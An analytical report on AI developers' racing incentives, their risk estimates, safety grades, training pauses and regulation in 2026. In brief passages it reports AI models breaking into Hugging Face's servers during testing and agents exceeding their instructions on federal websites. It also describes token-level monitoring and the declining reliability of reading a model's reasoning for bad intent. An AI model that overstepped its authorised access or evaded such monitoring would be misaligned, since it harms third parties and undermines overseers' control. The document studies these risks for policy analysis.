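Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a related problem of trust. They cite remarks from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor joined. In their model, two firms agree on the danger, but each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, and learns only after a delay whether the other has stopped. In a version with constant danger, both firms continue until disaster if trust is low. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If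 trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop will very probably do so.

Public disagreement about the risk could lower this trust. A developer that dismisses the danger gives its rivals reason to think it would never stop, so they may refuse to stop first. A pause could then fail even if that developer was bluffing or would have changed its mind as the danger became clearer.

### Whether there is a prize or a finish line

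Some race models assume that the contest ends once one winner takes the prize. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a strong version of this view from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". *Against racing to AGI* replies that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing suppose. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a newsletter essay, argues that the first lab to reach AGI would not capture the windfall that investors expect.

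So far, rivals have caught up quickly. Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the leading closed ones. That is evidence against a lasting lead today, but AI might later speed up its own development and widen a small gap.

Removing the finish line would weaken the pressure to race but not end it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a follower that doesn't mind losing will not undercut the leader on safety, so the leader can take full precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits continuously and never reach a finish line, but they still race when the danger is low because being ahead is more profitable. A developer that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will race as hard as if that were true, and its rivals may have to respond.

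Developers who expect a bigger prize from AI may also see more danger in it, since an AI powerful enough to give its owner lasting dominance might also be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Polborn's model can illustrate how this affects a race between two players, one sceptical of the danger and one worried about it. For the sceptic, winning is a tenth as good as a catastrophe is bad, and against a rival just like itself it would stop loosening restrictions at a risk of 6.7 per cent. The worried player thinks any given level of development is twice as dangerous as the sceptic does, but values winning four times as much. It keeps loosening restrictions until the risk is 20 per cent by its own estimate and 10 per cent by the sceptic's, and the sceptic has to follow.

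## What AI developers say the risk is

In the race models, a developer that dismisses the danger can force a worried rival to cut its precautions. It is hard to tell from leaders' statements whether real developers disagree that much. The heads of Anthropic and xAI have each given a numerical estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have described the danger only in words, and the heads of Meta, Mistral and the main Chinese developers have given no publicly known probability.

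People in the field call such a number "p(doom)", for probability of doom. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some use it to mean human extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two leaders who agree about the risks can therefore give different numbers because they define doom differently.

### Statements by company leaders

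Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the highest known figure of any company head. Asked for his p(doom) in an interview on 17 September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 25 per cent for Amodei and 10 to 20 per cent for Elon Musk of xAI.

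Amodei's warnings in 2026 were about narrower events or came with conditions. In January he warned of civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the whole internet. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far short of human extinction.

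Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a reporter on 30 July 2026 that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "very low". He refused to give a number or a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Six weeks later he told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable. The two statements are compatible, since a person can refuse a risk they consider small.

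Others at OpenAI have sounded more worried. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people consider right. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

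Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, described the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents as "early warning shots" at a summit in Dublin on 14 October. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) also reports that he thinks today's systems are too weak to cause major damage, but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security doesn't catch up. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that he expects AGI in two to three years and thinks the public debate dwells too much on a choice between doom and utopia. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that he was optimistic but that the underlying risk was "pretty high".

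At the Dublin summit, Microsoft's Brad Smith called 2026 "sobering" and asked for safety brakes and new laws. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the danger from frontier AI and sometimes dismiss it. It criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving the matter entirely to government guidance. That is weak evidence of what their leaders believe, because worried executives might also wait for the government to act. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

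### Which statements can be compared

Two estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same event, period and conditions. The two most comparable estimates are of the chance of human extinction within a decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it at over 10 per cent, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. On 23 October 2026, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, put it at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

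| Person and date | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic, September 2025 | AI goes "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | 25% |
| Musk, xAI, as reported in September 2026 | "Doom", not defined | Not stated | Not stated | 10% to 20% |
| Altman, OpenAI, July 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | Not stated | "Very low" |
| Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Not stated | Over 10% |
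| Turner, formerly Google DeepMind, October 2026 | AI kills humanity | 10 years | Not stated | 33% |
| Christiano, OpenAI board, September 2026 | Humans permanently lose control | Not stated | Someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment | He expects it |

Amodei and Musk are the only company heads who have given numbers, and neither has clearly specified what outcome his number covers or by when. Altman refers to extinction, which is narrower than the very bad outcomes to which Amodei gives a 25 per cent chance. If Amodei thought that two in five of those outcomes would kill everyone, his estimate would imply a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

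The period an estimate covers can make just as much difference. A 10 per cent chance over ten years grows to 27 per cent over thirty if the yearly risk stays constant, so Hubinger and Amodei might hold the same view. The conditions attached to an estimate matter too. Someone could share Christiano's expectation but see only a 2 per cent chance that anyone would build superintelligence without better alignment. That person would put the overall risk from this route at about 2 per cent, which Altman might well call very low.

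### Why a low rating for one model is compatible with a high p(doom)

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its model Claude Mythos 5.2 as low in November 2026, as Help Net Security reported. That rating covers only the model's own behaviour, while Amodei's 25 per cent also covers deliberate misuse, other companies' models, and models that nobody has built yet, so the two estimates don't contradict each other.

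Small risks also add up. Suppose the first of eight models has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each later model carries twice the risk of the one before. The eighth has a 12.8 per cent chance, and the chance that at least one of the eight causes a catastrophe is 23 per cent. A developer could truthfully rate the first few models as low-risk and still give a p(doom) close to Amodei's.

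OpenAI describes a similar pattern in its own models. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, one of its main safety checks. Alignment can therefore improve from one model to the next while the company becomes less certain about later models.

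There is much less disagreement about today's systems. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that these systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Hassabis takes a similar view. The disputes are mostly about how quickly systems will become more dangerous and whether safety methods will keep up.

Company reports cannot settle those disputes, partly because "low" has no fixed numerical meaning. The Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. It also recommends measurable thresholds to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. None of the nine companies it assessed scored above D+ for existential safety, which covers their plans for preventing an extreme catastrophe.

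### A rough estimate of relative diversity

With two developers, δ is half the gap between their estimates. With more than two, the standard deviation of the estimates can replace it. The standard deviation equals δ when half the developers estimate r + δ and half estimate r − δ. Relative diversity, δ/r, then depends heavily on what one assumes about the companies whose leaders have given no number.

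| Companies included | Assumed estimates | Average | Relative diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and xAI | 25% and 20% | 22.5% | 0.11 |
| Anthropic and xAI | 25% and 10% | 17.5% | 0.43 |
| Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI | 25%, 20% and 5% | 16.7% | 0.51 |
| Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI | 25%, 20% and 1% | 15.3% | 0.67 |
| The nine in the *AI Safety Index* | 25%, 20% and seven at 10% | 12.8% | 0.42 |
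| The nine in the *AI Safety Index* | 25%, 20% and seven at 1% | 5.8% | 1.56 |

Only the first two rows use only published numbers, and they fall in the range where Merhej's simulations showed little or no harm. If OpenAI's leaders put the risk at 1 per cent, relative diversity is about 0.67. Under Merhej's learning rule, with an average estimate of 15 per cent, this much disagreement would lower contributions from 42 to 38 per cent and the share of successful groups from 50 to 41 per cent. The harm becomes severe as relative diversity approaches 1, where contributions fall to 26 per cent. The last row is outside the range Merhej and colleagues simulated, because relative diversity cannot exceed 1 when half the agents are on each side of the average.

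These figures support only a range, from about 0.1 to above 1. The lower part is more plausible for the few frontier companies, whose leaders all acknowledge a serious danger. The upper part is plausible only if the silent companies think the risk is close to zero. Mistral's public statements suggest that it may think so, but little is known about the Chinese developers' views.

P(doom) also differs from risk perception in the game because it includes the chance that the group misses its target. Suppose two developers both think that too little safety work would lead to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. One sees a 30 per cent chance that the industry will do too little and the other sees a 2 per cent chance, so their p(doom) figures are 24 and 1.6 per cent. Those figures give a relative diversity of 0.88, even though both developers have the same risk perception in the game's terms, 80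 per cent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that developers' choices change the risk and that the right choices can make it very small. Two people could therefore give the same low p(doom), one because they expect everyone to be careful and the other because they think carelessness is harmless, but only the second has little reason to contribute to safety.

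### Disagreement within companies

Estimates vary within companies as well as between them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives did not understand how severe the risks were.

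OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could delay releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic also argued that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Mills's two dozen sources are too few to show what most employees think, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The sources were anonymous, but their accounts fit with public statements by people who gave their names. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Hubinger's colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

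In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years. The median estimate was 5 per cent, but a minority with high estimates pulled the average up to 14.4 per cent. A standard deviation is always at least as large as the gap between the average and the median, which is 9.4 points, so relative diversity among these researchers was at least 9.4/14.4, or 0.65. The survey predates the rapid progress and the incidents of 2026, so researchers may answer differently now.

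It's not obvious whose risk estimate counts as a company's. If executives make the decisions, their staff's worries affect safety spending only when employees can put pressure on them, for example by resigning or refusing to work on a model. Two companies whose leaders agree about the risk could then behave differently because one depends more on worried researchers. Disagreement among staff can also make it harder for rivals to predict whether a company would keep a promise to slow down.

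### Why estimates differ and persist

Some of the evidence is private. Pachocki bases his expectation that AI will increasingly drive its own development on OpenAI's internal results, and Mills's sources described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. A developer months behind has not seen such systems and may reasonably be less alarmed. But private evidence cannot easily explain why employees of the same company disagree, unless the executives have not looked closely at what their researchers found.

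If developers' risk estimates differ mainly because of private evidence, making that evidence public should bring the estimates closer. A partial test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing. Amodei took the rival's failure as evidence about the whole industry and gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting slower development. Others thought such incidents showed less. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), some observers noted that people had disabled some guardrails beforehand.

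When people start from different assumptions, shared evidence narrows their disagreement only if it is very strong. Suppose one leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 20, and both think an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, each doubles the odds. The first estimate rises to 2 per cent and the second to 33, so the gap between them grows from 19 to 31 points, while relative diversity barely changes, from 0.90 to 0.89. If they thought the incident was a hundred times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, their estimates would rise to 50 and 96 per cent and relative diversity would fall to 0.31.

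There is little evidence on which to base an initial estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, because nothing comparable has happened. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". According to Axios, an estimate of 10 per cent from inside a lab can simply express great uncertainty. Leaders who are guessing may not act on small differences between their estimates, which is another reason not to read much into the gap between Amodei's and Musk's.

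Disagreement about risk can persist if researchers choose employers partly by how worried they are. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company for some responsible practice, and Coxon's departure shows that worried people also leave. If worried researchers gather at one company, its managers hear more warnings and its rivals' managers hear fewer. Amodei argues that competition for staff also does some good. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Companies' safety practices could then become more alike even as their beliefs about risk grow further apart, though this is Amodei's own account of his company's influence.

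Commercial interest would also explain some of the pattern. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a general slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the worries "made up" and supporters of open-weight models were much less keen on slowing down. A slowdown could protect the leading companies, whereas Nvidia sells the chips that rapid development requires. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal.

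But the concern about risk could come first, since people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely both to found a frontier company and to fear what it builds. Amodei worked on AI risks with Christiano in 2016, before Anthropic existed, so his concern can't have begun as a way to protect Anthropic's lead. Self-interest might still affect how he thinks the industry should respond.

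Leaders may also make statements to influence their audience. Critics described Hubinger's warning as "fear marketing" because it came weeks before Anthropic's share sale. Altman had an incentive to play down the risk when he called the odds very low, because he was in Washington to meet lawmakers. The Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

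Statements deserve more trust when the speaker gives something up to make them. Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company, so his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing. By contrast, an executive who supports a pause only if every competitor joins gives up nothing unless they all do. According to the Future of Life Institute, the calls for a pause that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made in the first half of 2026 all had conditions of this kind.

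### Whether outside evaluators have narrowed the gap

Outside evaluators could replace some private evidence with evidence that all developers accept. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that the team can examine the training process as well as the finished models. By November, evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

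There is no direct evidence yet that such work has brought estimates closer together. Amodei's estimate of 25 per cent dates from 2025, before the embedded evaluators started, and no company head is known to have given comparable figures before and after a shared test. The evidence about policy is more encouraging. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face incident in August, and Amodei cited its findings when he called for slower development in September. Altman and Musk responded favourably to his proposal, though Altman could draw on OpenAI's own knowledge of the incident and may not have needed METR's findings. Huang dismissed the worries at about the same time, so any convergence did not include everyone.

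Even a thorough test measures only how existing models behave, and developers disagree mainly about future ones. Two companies could accept every result of an evaluation and still disagree about whether the next generation will be controllable. Shared tests would narrow the gap between the companies' risk estimates more if they agreed beforehand which results should raise or lower those estimates, and by how much.

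## What AI developers contribute to safety

Total safety investment depends on what developers spend and give up, regardless of what their leaders say in interviews. Outsiders cannot calculate the total because the companies do not publish comparable accounts of their contributions. The public evidence consists of a few figures and goals, some research and outside tests, a set of independent grades, and several delays that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced since August 2026.

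### What can be measured

The number of safety staff would be the simplest measure, but no reliable count covers all the frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) says that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Even an exact count would need a rule for people who work on both capabilities and safety.

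In a rare disclosure in August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though the proportion varies widely between tasks, according to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练* (2026). Software checks every token (a word or part of a word) and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigation system. OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Monitoring's share of the company's total computing power depends on how much activity is monitored. If that activity took up 30 per cent of the total, monitoring would need another 6 per cent. Without similar figures from its rivals, nobody can tell whether OpenAI contributes more than they do.

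Published research is easier to find but harder to evaluate. Counting papers gives a minor result the same value as a breakthrough and leaves out unpublished work. Anthropic also sets itself public goals with deadlines. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one from February about its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The company wanted its own staff and software to find ways round these safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so through its bug bounty programme. It completed the goal on 6 October, 87 days early. This is evidence of progress on a difficult task, but it doesn't show what the work cost, and Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

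Outside tests do little for safety unless the tester is independent and the company acts on the results. A company could pay for many tests and still release a model that did badly on them. To check independence, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their financial and other ties to each evaluator. It also found that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

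The AI Safety Fund, a joint research fund that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2023, comes closest to the common account in the collective-risk game. It was announced with more than 10 million dollars, part of it from philanthropists. That is very little for companies of their size, though the figure excludes their own safety spending.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* compares the companies' safety practices but not their spending. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. It drew on company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks, press reports, and a survey of the companies.

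Seven independent experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best. They judged the companies against fixed standards, not against one another, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Grade in winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
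| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

xAI has published a safety framework, but the Institute found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models. The company could therefore cross a threshold without having to do anything about it. DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a full framework, and Mistral's models also did badly on safety benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba have no published framework either. The Institute attributes the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to Chinese regulation and not to their own initiative.

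The grades depend heavily on openness. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and answering it was one of the indicators. A secretive company may do more than its grade suggests. The Institute could not independently check companies' claims. It also could not assess spending on the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), because companies rarely disclose it. The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed about small gaps, such as the one between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

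A small company's F hardly affects overall safety if that is the sum of all companies' efforts. But if safety depends on the company with the weakest effort, the companies with the lowest grades matter most, provided that their models are capable enough to be dangerous. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the Institute chose companies for the index in April, but the Institute kept it in because it was still investing in advanced AI.

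### Grades and stated risk estimates

The ranking matches what leaders have said about the risk at the top and bottom, but poorly in between. Amodei has given the highest risk estimate and his company has the highest grade, while Mistral's leaders play down the danger and their company has the lowest. Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is fairly close to Amodei's, yet xAI received a failing grade and fell from fourth place to seventh. OpenAI came second, although Altman calls the odds of extinction very low.

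xAI's fall may partly reflect less disclosure, since this was the first time it had not answered the survey. Musk may also think that the danger comes mainly from his rivals' AI, in which case his worry would be a reason to catch up with them. Or the estimate may have little influence on how the company is run. Whatever the explanation, Anthropic and xAI look similar by their leaders' estimates and very different by their grades. A worried developer can contribute as little as a sceptical one, so the spread of stated estimates is a poor guide to the spread of contributions.

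Nine companies are too few to show whether higher risk estimates cause greater safety efforts. Even if all nine company heads had given numbers, the correlation between their estimates and their companies' grades would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A strong correlation could also have another cause. The three companies with the best grades also lead in capability, so their experience with dangerous models could explain both their worry and their precautions.

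Some of the correlation would also come from how the grade is calculated, because one indicator measures whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. A chief executive who speaks openly about extinction can improve the company's grade without spending anything on safety.

Changes within one company would be better evidence, because its size, country and founders stay roughly the same. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and slowed its training after its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. But the incident may have raised the leaders' estimates of the danger, embarrassed the company, attracted lawmakers' attention and exposed weaknesses in its security. Any of these could have led to the slowdown.

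### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI announced its first pause on 7 August. Early tests suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI stopped work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and postponed the model's wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). It released the model less than four weeks later, in early September.

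On 18 August, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) confirms it. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. 财联社 pointed out that the two weeks had probably begun around the time of the earlier announcement, so the two pauses should not be added together. It also mocked such announcements as the latest way for American AI companies to show off how powerful their models are.

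In late September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. In one case they had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged.

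OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier training, this time without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day pause, which would mean the pause began several days before OpenAI made it public.

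Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Axios covered the announcement in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

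Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

The six-week delay seems to postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can begin the later run with better methods and make up much of the lost time.

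Lifland expects more from a waiting period between developing a model and using it for AI research. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

| Waiting period | Postponement of fully automated AI research | Postponement of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

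These are medians with wide uncertainty. The 14-day figures assume that the rule stays in place throughout a period of very rapid progress, but Anthropic has so far adopted it only as an experiment. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the comparison suggests that the size of a developer's sacrifice is a poor measure of the protection it provides.

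Outsiders also cannot check how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computing power for later training stages anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably bring out a whistleblower. This is somewhat reassuring, but a whistleblower would need to know what the company had planned to do without the pause.

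### Restraint that depends on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic made these delays without waiting for anyone else. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). The companies are less willing to promise longer pauses on their own. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally when their models approached certain danger limits. Some cited conditions that depend on competitors.

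Such conditions can loosen or tighten a developer's standards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protections would tighten its standards if every relevant competitor could show that it had catastrophic risk under control.

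A developer can make the first kind of adjustment if even one rival is careless, but can make the second only if all of them are careful. Suppose it has eight rivals, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of taking strong precautions. The chance that all eight do so is only 17 per cent, which leaves an 83 per cent chance that at least one does not. With two rivals, the chance that both do is 64 per cent. A promise to tighten precautions is therefore more likely to take effect if it depends on only the few companies with the most capable models, as Anthropic's does.

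Clauses that let a developer loosen its precautions when a rival takes fewer make disagreement about risk more harmful. Total safety investment falls once because a sceptical developer contributes less, and may fall again because a worried developer reduces its own precautions in response. Companies defend these clauses by arguing that a careful developer that stopped alone could lose its influence to a less careful one. A promise to match rivals' precautions can also encourage sceptics to contribute if they want their rivals to slow down.

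In September 2026, people inside the leading AI companies called for an industry-wide slowdown. Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios reported that executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone.

The American government declined, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. Condon reported that President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives and make a slowdown easier to monitor and coordinate.

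People who want to slow AI development still disagree about how much restraint is enough. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slower development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. In the game's terms, they disagree about the threshold, so Amodei could contribute everything he thinks necessary and still fall far short of what Lifland thinks the group needs.

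### Legal minimums and the Paris Call

A law can require every developer it covers to contribute to safety, no matter how low the developer's risk estimate is. Three US states have passed such laws for frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the laws' main requirements.

| Arrangement | Start | What a less worried developer must do |
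|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, if its annual revenue exceeds 500 million dollars |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar requirements and, from 2028, undergo an annual independent audit if it is a large frontier developer |
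| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | Nothing unless it signs |

These duties make developers disclose more, but none of them sets a minimum amount of money, computing power or delay. A developer that thinks the danger is small could publish a framework with undemanding thresholds. xAI's framework shows that publishing thresholds does not guarantee that they affect decisions. The Illinois audits may help, but much less if auditors check only whether a company follows its own weak rules. In New York, the fine for a first violation is at most 1 million dollars, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue limit, and the bad publicity could cost the company more.

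A binding minimum would not necessarily raise the total either. In the earlier example where danger falls gradually, three worried players pay a total of 289 euros and three sceptics pay nothing. If a law made each sceptic pay 20 euros, the worried players would cut their payments by 60 euros and the total would stay at 289. But if each player had only 40 euros to spend, the worried players would already be paying all of it, and the same law would raise the total from 120 to 180 euros. A minimum also helps when safety depends on whoever contributes least.

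In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

The Paris Call, announced on 9 November, is voluntary. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. A sceptical signer could decide that testing was not appropriate in its case.

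The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google, which ranks third in the *AI Safety Index*, has not taken on even these loose obligations. Its absence is not good evidence that its leaders are unworried, since Hassabis has often warned of serious danger. The shared alerts may be the most useful part of the agreement because they could give developers more evidence in common, but a company that stays out does not have to share its own incidents.

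### Joint funding and shared tools

A worried developer could also make precautions cheaper for a sceptical one, as payments between agents did in Merhej's simulations. No frontier developer is known to pay a rival to take more precautions, but giving away safety tools has a similar purpose. Amodei says Anthropic's strategy includes publishing safety techniques that other companies can adopt.

In the 40-euro game, a sceptic who puts the risk at 30 per cent will pay at most 12 euros, so a more worried player would have to cover the other 8 euros of the sceptic's 20-euro equal share. This 40 per cent cut in cost has the same effect on the sceptic as raising their risk estimate from 30 to 50 per cent.

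Free tools may not cut costs by that much. A company that received OpenAI's monitoring software free would save the work of developing it but would still need computing power to run it. It could also leave the software unused, whereas the agents in Merhej's simulations received money only if they contributed. A joint fund could come closer to that arrangement by covering part of the running costs for any developer that agreed to outside testing. A sceptical company would then have obligations only if it took the money.

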